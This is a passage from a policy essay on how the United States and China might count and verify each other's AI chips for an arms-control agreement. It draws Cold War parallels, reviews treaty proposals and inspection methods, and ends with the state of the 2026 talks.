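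*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025 are available to rent. This figure covers the whole rental market, not just China's share. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses computing power unless it adopts rules like those that require banks to identify their customers. The usual inequality may be reversed here, since the American government may not know what Chinese companies rent, while the companies do.

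Renting also helps explain why estimates of China's computing power differ. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which 1.2 million came from legal imports and domestic production and the rest from smuggling. ChinaTalk's total was 2.7 million, including rented computing. A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated how much computing China's AI industry needed and reached 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk admits that the second method involved much more guesswork, and the analyst already knew the first result.

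### Whether intelligence agencies could do better

Intelligence agencies can intercept messages and recruit informants, so they might count more accurately than analysts who use public evidence. Optimists expect American and Chinese agencies to be able to estimate each other's chip totals to within 5 percent, which they consider good enough for a simple agreement. They reason that companies keep ordinary business records and nobody will try hard to falsify them until an agreement is close. Governments that wanted a deal could also help each other confirm the numbers.

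Skeptics reply that if SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg could differ by 50 percent, the agencies may not do much better in the next few years. Each government might also have good reason to distrust documents from the other's manufacturers, and the two might have to settle their differences quickly.

The optimists' argument about records is stronger for American chips than for Chinese ones. Nvidia wrote its accounts for investors, who could sue over false figures, and had no treaty in mind. Chinese buyers have had a reason to hide their purchases since October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips. Smugglers were using front companies and third countries long before any agreement was in sight. ChinaTalk could only hope that the American government secretly had a credible estimate.

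A margin of 5 percent would also be much more demanding for Washington than for Beijing. For China's 1.9 million H100-equivalents, the margin would be about 95,000, only slightly more than the data center at Horinger. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States. Applied to the 20 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025, that share is about 14.4 million, and 5 percent of it is 720,000, nearly nine data centers the size of Horinger.

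### What the uncounted chips do to a deal

The uncounted share is the fraction of a state's AI chips that its rival's count misses. An invented example shows how it affects an agreement. State A has 10 units of chips, and State B's count misses 5 percent of them. State B has 1 unit, and State A's count misses 30 percent of it. Each state agrees to destroy 90 percent of its counted chips.

| | State A | State B |
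|---|---|---|
| Chips before the deal | 10 | 1 |
| Uncounted | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Counted | 9.5 | 0.7 |
| Counted chips left after the deal | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| All chips left after the deal | 1.45 | 0.37 |

State A's advantage falls from 10:1 to about 3.9:1. With perfect counts it would have stayed at 10:1.

Deeper cuts make the uncounted chips more important. If a state's uncounted share is *u* and it destroys a fraction *d* of its counted chips, it keeps 1 − *d*(1 − *u*) of its original stock. In the example, destroying half the counted chips would leave State A with an 8.1:1 lead, while destroying 99 percent would reduce that lead to 1.9:1. State A therefore has good reason to demand a better count before it agrees to deep cuts.

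State B also has reason to worry. State A's 0.5 units of hidden chips exceed both State B's 0.3 hidden units and everything State B has left after the deal. The more open state can thus leave its rival with the larger absolute uncertainty. With stocks of 10 and 1, this happens whenever State A's uncounted share is more than a tenth of State B's, which here means more than 3 percent. In the earlier example of two states with 100 facts each, the more open state always had less left to hide, but this need not be true when one state has ten times as many chips.

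Current estimates allow a rough version of the same calculation. Suppose the United States has 14.4 million H100-equivalents and China misses 5 percent of them. Nobody has measured that share, so the 5 percent is only an assumption. Suppose also that American agencies correctly count China's 1.2 million from legal imports and domestic production but miss every smuggled chip. The results depend heavily on how much smuggling there has been:

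| | Low estimate of smuggling | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled H100-equivalents | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1.6 million |
| China's uncounted share | 19 percent | 35 percent | 57 percent |
| American advantage before the deal | 9.7:1 | 7.7:1 | 5.1:1 |
| After each side destroys 90 percent of its counted chips | 5.1:1 | 2.7:1 | 1.2:1 |

American agencies would probably know about some of the smuggled chips, but they could miss some of Huawei's output. The high estimate would still worry any American negotiator because, if it were right, a deal that seemed to preserve a large American lead would leave the two countries almost equal.

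The United States would have about 720,000 hidden H100-equivalents in all three cases, slightly more than China in the central case. The American figure could grow quickly even if China's counting got no worse. If Chinese analysts missed 5 percent of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026, the hidden stock would grow by 1.15 million, more than Huawei's output for the year.

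## Which Cold War solutions could work for AI chips

Public records leave too many chips uncounted to support deep cuts, so recent proposals would have governments open their data centers and chip factories to each other. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the most detailed one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the treaty, which would ban very large training runs and put nearly all AI chips under inspection. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

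### What the proposals would reveal

Under the draft, each government would have to disclose a great deal about its chips:

| Disclosure | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections of the chips in every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | 120 days after the treaty takes effect |
| Updates to that register | Every 90 days |
| Any planned transfer of AI chips | 14 days in advance |
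| New chips, from the making of processors and memory to installation | Continuous |
| Broken and surplus chips, which count as working until officials certify their destruction | Continuous |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rules would apply to small companies but few individuals. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips, so inspectors would check the register. For medium-sized training runs, developers would also have to give inspectors supervised access to all their code and data, far more than counting chips requires. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the treaty's drawbacks.

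*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier survey from the same institute, describes two ways to make the first count. Governments can report their chips and let inspectors confirm the figures, or inspectors can watch the fabrication plants and follow each chip from there. Watching the plants would miss every chip made before the inspectors arrived. The 2025 draft therefore also requires governments to find existing chips, on the grounds that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their share of the total.

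*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues published at Oxford in July 2025, describes the trade-off between transparency and security as the central political challenge for some AI agreements. It also points out that negative claims are harder to prove than to disprove. Even a hundred clean inspections would not quite prove a government's claim that it has no hidden chips, but one undeclared warehouse of them would disprove it. Proving such a claim would probably be harder for China, because outsiders have fewer independent records to check it against.

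Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify compliance with rules about data-center computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Aaron Scher worked on all three reports, so their optimistic conclusions are not independent of one another.

### Payment in another form

The Soviet Union wanted troop cuts in return for allowing overflights, and China might want better chips in return for allowing inspections. Unlike troop cuts, this concession would itself make it easier to count China's chips, since an American company that sells a chip openly knows its serial number and its buyer. But sales records would not cover Huawei's output or chips already smuggled into China, so counting those would still require China to admit inspectors.

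The offer may not be worth much to Beijing. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under license, and that Chinese companies had ordered few while China tried to build its own supply. Beijing might be more interested in renting computing from foreign data centers, because Washington had just restricted it.

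Many Americans would object to either concession. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that Washington should not even consider letting China have more powerful chips in return for limits on its open-source AI models, which anyone can download and modify. The article notes that some members of Congress want tighter chip controls. A more basic problem is that trading chips for chip inspections is a little like trading bombers for overflights, because it adds to the stock that the agreement is supposed to limit.

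### Remote observation

Satellites could count missile silos, and the biggest data centers are similarly large and fixed in place. Scher and colleagues think sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and intelligence services could probably find sites as small as 10,000. They are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect sites below 100 to be hard to find.

Suppose the services could find every site with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents but no smaller ones. China could then hide 660,000, Epoch AI's central estimate of the number smuggled, in fewer than 70 sites. The United States could hide the 720,000 in the earlier example in just over 70.

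Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let many data centers act as one, which would make small sites matter more. Partly for this reason, they would rather track chips than search for secret buildings. According to Harack and colleagues, remote observation can show in broad terms how a rival is investing in computing and electricity, but it cannot reliably show the details of its computations.

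Neither government could easily object to satellites, since both use them. They could more easily object to hacking, though the 2025 draft counts cyber operations among the national technical means that states may use for verification. If a chip treaty extended the 1972 promise of non-interference to hacking, a company that fixed a security hole in its network might be violating the treaty. Companies and the agencies that protect government networks would be very unlikely to accept such a rule.

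### Declarations in stages

The American outline of August 1955 had both sides hand over matching lists in stages. Scher and colleagues describe a staged alternative to their 120-day deadline. Governments would declare and centralize sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, sites above 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones later. They warn that the extra time could help a government hide chips.

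Stages based on size would also be unequal. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, and companies have publicized many of the largest sites. Huawei's data center at Horinger would be too small for the first stage. The United States would probably declare more at the start, but China would already know much of it. China's most informative declarations would come later, and American negotiators would worry that China might withdraw before making them.

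Stages based on shares of each country's stock would be fairer. Each government could declare the sites holding the first quarter of its chips, then the next quarter. But this would require the two sides to agree on roughly how many chips each had, which is what the declarations are supposed to establish.

If a Chinese register listed smuggled Nvidia chips by serial number, American investigators could trace them to the first buyer and prosecute the people who passed them on. The Soviet Union did not have this problem with its missiles. Chinese owners would have good reason to leave out their smuggled chips, which are the ones Washington finds hardest to count. An amnesty for declared chips might persuade owners to list them, though American prosecutors would probably dislike it.

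Scher and Thiergart also recommend interviews and whistleblower programs to check claims about chip production. These would probably work better in the United States, where an engineer can speak to a reporter at less personal risk, so they could make openness more unequal.

### Quotas and common instruments

The 1992 Open Skies Treaty gave its two largest parties equal flight quotas and set the same camera limits for all members. A chip agreement could give each side an equal number of surprise visits and require both to use the same counting equipment.

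Equal visits would favor the side with more chips. As an invented example, suppose that China declares 100 sites and the United States declares 1,000 of the same size. Each has falsified the count at five sites, and each must accept 20 random visits a year:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sites visited | 20 percent | 2 percent |
| Chance of visiting at least one falsified site | 68 percent | 10 percent |

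The United States would have to accept about 200 visits a year to give China the same chance of catching a violation. American companies would complain about the disruption and the risk to their secrets. But without the extra visits, China would have little reason to trust the American total. Either way, the visits would cover only declared sites.

Devices on the chips might replace some of the visits. Scher and Thiergart describe a chip that proves its location by answering signals from servers around the world. Each response time sets a maximum distance between the chip and that server, so inspectors could learn the chip's general location without entering the building. But a government that extracted the chip's secret cryptographic key could make another device answer for it. Chips made without the device would also go unmonitored until someone retrofitted them. And Beijing might reasonably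 suspect that an American chip built to report its location also sends other information.

In the 2025 draft, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop devices that can resist a state trying to cheat without being caught. They would rely on physical inspections until then.

### Narrow measurement and trusted third parties

The X-ray machine outside the Votkinsk missile factory revealed one dimension of a missile and little else. Scher and colleagues cite the factory monitoring as a precedent, though they admit that a chip's appearance reveals much less about what it can do than a missile's does. For now, inspectors could recognize AI chips by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and specialized circuits.

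One narrow version would put inspectors only where factories join processors to memory. They could get a good count of new chips from known plants without seeing how anyone made the parts, but they would miss undeclared plants and all older chips. The count would also reveal how quickly production was growing, which Huawei would prefer to keep secret.

Much of the monitoring on the American side would have to happen in Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced processors. Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar one for chips. Taiwan's government might still object to Chinese inspectors at its most valuable factories, and China's might object to any arrangement that treated Taiwan as a state.

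A trusted third party could be a machine instead of an agency. Harack and colleagues propose a data center that both governments have verified and that can process secret information without revealing it to either. Scher and Thiergart explain how such a place could check the use of chips:

1. An ordinary data center keeps a log of everything its chips do.
2. Inspectors choose some of the logged jobs, and the trusted data center runs parts of them again.
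3. If the results match, the inspectors accept the log and add up the chip-hours it accounts for.
4. They check whether the remaining chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden training run.

The last step requires an almost complete log. Ten thousand H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the log accounts for 7.1 million, the chips could have performed about 1.8 × 10²³ operations in the missing 100,000 chip-hours, running at half their rated speed. The 2025 draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. One month's gap would allow less than a fifth of that, but six such gaps would together exceed it.

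This method would protect secrets better than having an inspector read the code, but it checks only chips inspectors already know about. It also depends on a building that both governments trust completely, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

### Production data and export controls

Aerial photographs could have helped aim American bombers as well as warn of an attack. Similarly, Washington could use data on Chinese chip production both to check whether China was keeping to a limit and to decide which supplies to cut off. If inspectors learned that a Chinese memory plant depended on one foreign machine that it could not replace, the US government could restrict that machine and its spare parts.

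This parallel is an inference, but some recent writing comes close to drawing it. Mark Daley, a professor at Canada's Western University, warns in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that monitors could learn where a country's computing bottlenecks are. MacCarthy and Schonander say nobody should use safety talks to limit Chinese AI capabilities, which is the purpose of export controls. They expect Beijing to see pressure on its open-source models as a disguised attempt to limit those capabilities.

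Inspections would also cover much of the same technology that some people want to restrict. Scher and colleagues would start by monitoring memory, processors, packaging and the lithography machines that print circuits. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg oppose AI arms control and want Washington to restrict lithography tools and advanced packaging, among other things.

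The draft treaty would remove part of the danger by presuming approval for chip sales between members. But sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China. The United States could therefore keep its controls on equipment while its inspectors learned which equipment China lacked most.

The risk to China is in one way greater than the Soviet risk was, because Washington uses export controls in peacetime, while American bombers would have used the photographs only in a war. The US Commerce Department announced new restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November. But losing a supplier does much less harm than being bombed, and information about a bottleneck loses its value once China finds a substitute.

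Chinese officials have not been specific about inspection. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said Beijing wanted dialogue based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", with the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI. The reported remarks did not mention inspection or transparency. But suspicion of American motives is easy to find. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators expected Washington to tighten its controls further even as it sought talks.

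The United States could promise not to use inspection data for export controls, but China would have trouble proving a violation, since American officials could say they had learned the same facts elsewhere. An agreement to freeze the controls would be easier to check. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of the safety talks. That would simplify the talks but rule out the assurance that China might value most.

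### How chips differ from missiles

A truck can carry thousands of AI chips, and the chips need no crews or test flights that might reveal them. Most also do civilian work. Daley places large AI clusters between missile silos and the fermenters used in biotechnology. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so inspectors learn little from seeing one. An AI cluster is easier to find than a fermenter, but it too can switch between commercial and military work.

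Private companies own most of the chips and the secrets around them. The Soviet government could order its missile factory to admit Americans, but the US government would have to compel competing companies that could sue. Scher and colleagues would let companies keep their large data centers if these were monitored, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a shared site and use them remotely. They note that the US Constitution lets the government take private property for public purposes if it compensates the owners.

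China has also bought many of its chips from the United States, whereas the Soviet Union built its own missiles. The sales records give Washington a partial count of China's chips, and it never had such records for Soviet weapons. The count will become less useful if Chinese companies keep turning away from American chips.

Hidden chips can become more dangerous with age. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train an AI to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 100,000 hidden chips could do after two years what took 900,000 at the start. Their draft restricts AI research partly for this reason, but research is much harder to monitor than chips.

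The most important difference between the Cold War and AI may be the value of being ahead. In the Cold War, each side could destroy the other even if its rival had more missiles, so both could eventually accept rough parity. Daley points out that AI may have no similar point at which both sides would settle. If a large enough lead gives lasting dominance, the leader has little reason to accept monitoring. On chips, the United States is closer to its large missile lead of 1964 than to the rough parity of 1972.

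A limit on training avoids part of this problem, because it would be the same for both countries however many chips they owned. But the leader would still give up the chance to pull further ahead, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would cede the American lead.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let monitors watch them. He argues that better monitoring could reduce the chance of even this deal. AI can help an analyst spot an undeclared run, but it can also help the analyst extract secrets from records that look harmless. A series of reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computing is. A government also has to consider what its rival could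 learn from the same records five years later, with better AI.

A government that fears spying will release less data. Its rival then becomes less certain that the government is complying, and domestic opponents of the deal use that uncertainty to demand stricter proof. Stricter proof requires more access, which increases the fear of spying.

Daley draws the political part of this argument from the nuclear test ban. A country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The technique was real, but nobody knew how practical it would be. Opponents of a ban stressed the easiest version of the technique, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to carry out. Both sides could cite technical evidence, but it did not settle how much risk to accept.

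The Cold War record only partly supports Daley's argument. Better satellites made the 1972 agreements easier because the satellites worked without Soviet cooperation. His argument applies best to monitoring that depends on the other side providing data or access, as much of the monitoring in the chip proposals does. Coe and Vaynman's model implies the same.

Daley proposes "filterability" as a partial remedy. The inspected side should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, and the system should separate evidence of compliance from other information. He reports that researchers have measured and reduced leaks of this other information in six limited verification tasks. Nobody has shown that filterability would work for a whole agreement against a hostile state.

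Harack and colleagues are more hopeful. They concluded that a few years of engineering could make verification acceptable, even assuming that militaries and intelligence agencies would use AI for their most sensitive work. Their conclusion is compatible with Daley's, because he does not deny that the machines could be built but doubts that better machines would settle how much risk governments will accept.

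### The case against counting

Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia, reject AI arms control altogether. They call it a "category error" to apply the "count-and-cap" methods of arms control to a general-purpose technology. The same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email with no change that an inspector could see. Countries compete through computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity, none of which Dodge and Hochberg consider suited to inspections or ceilings. They disclose that the AI model Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument and that they then edited it.

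Their example is a good argument against counting what models do, but a weaker one against counting chips, which are physical objects that come from a small number of factories. The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues limits how much computing goes into a training run, which can be measured without knowing what the model will later write. Harack and colleagues had already argued in 2025 that chips are easier to control verifiably than data or algorithms, for the same reason.

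Dodge and Hochberg would rather have the United States and its allies restrict China's access to the whole chip supply chain, including chips "already in the wild". Their plan still depends on some of the same counting, because Washington would need to know where those chips are. They describe current enforcement as leaky and give several examples of Chinese buyers getting around it.

They also expect China to cheat, because American courts enforce treaties while the Communist Party can ignore them. This is a reason to demand good verification, but verification may not be enough. Dodge and Hochberg point out that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did not act. Even if inspectors discovered a hidden data center in time, Washington might hesitate to abandon the treaty or impose sanctions.

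Their most persuasive argument is about incentives. China is behind in advanced models and chips, so a slowdown would help it catch up, and a country that expects to win the race has little reason to agree to a slowdown. Scher and colleagues would answer that no country wins if the AI they are racing to build kills everyone. The disagreement is largely about how dangerous advanced AI is, which no method of counting chips can resolve.

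### The talks in late 2026

The official talks between Washington and Beijing are much less ambitious than any of these proposals. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, an earlier attempt in Geneva in May 2024 went badly partly because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the discussion drifted toward trade and politics.

When Trump visited China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to try government talks on AI again, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments held the first of these talks in September during trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Later that month, the leaders met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and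 Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that two days before the leaders met again, neither side had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

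At that meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). They did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Trump spoke against global AI regulation, while Xi called for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

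An incident channel avoids the problem of unequal openness because each government decides what to report. For the same reason, neither side can use it to check the other's chips. MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to stay at this level for now, with experts exchanging methods and neither side demanding anything in return.

Technical work could still prepare for a count. Daley recommends joint testing before governments commit to treaty positions. He cites as a precedent the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing methods that governments later used in the verification system for a complete nuclear test ban. He thinks the work on AI would have to move much faster and could start with unofficial exercises. American and Chinese engineers could begin by counting the chips in one ordinary commercial data center in each country. Like the trial area that Washington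 proposed in 1956, this exercise would be separate from any actual limits. It would show how accurately inspectors could count chips and how much else they learned in the process.
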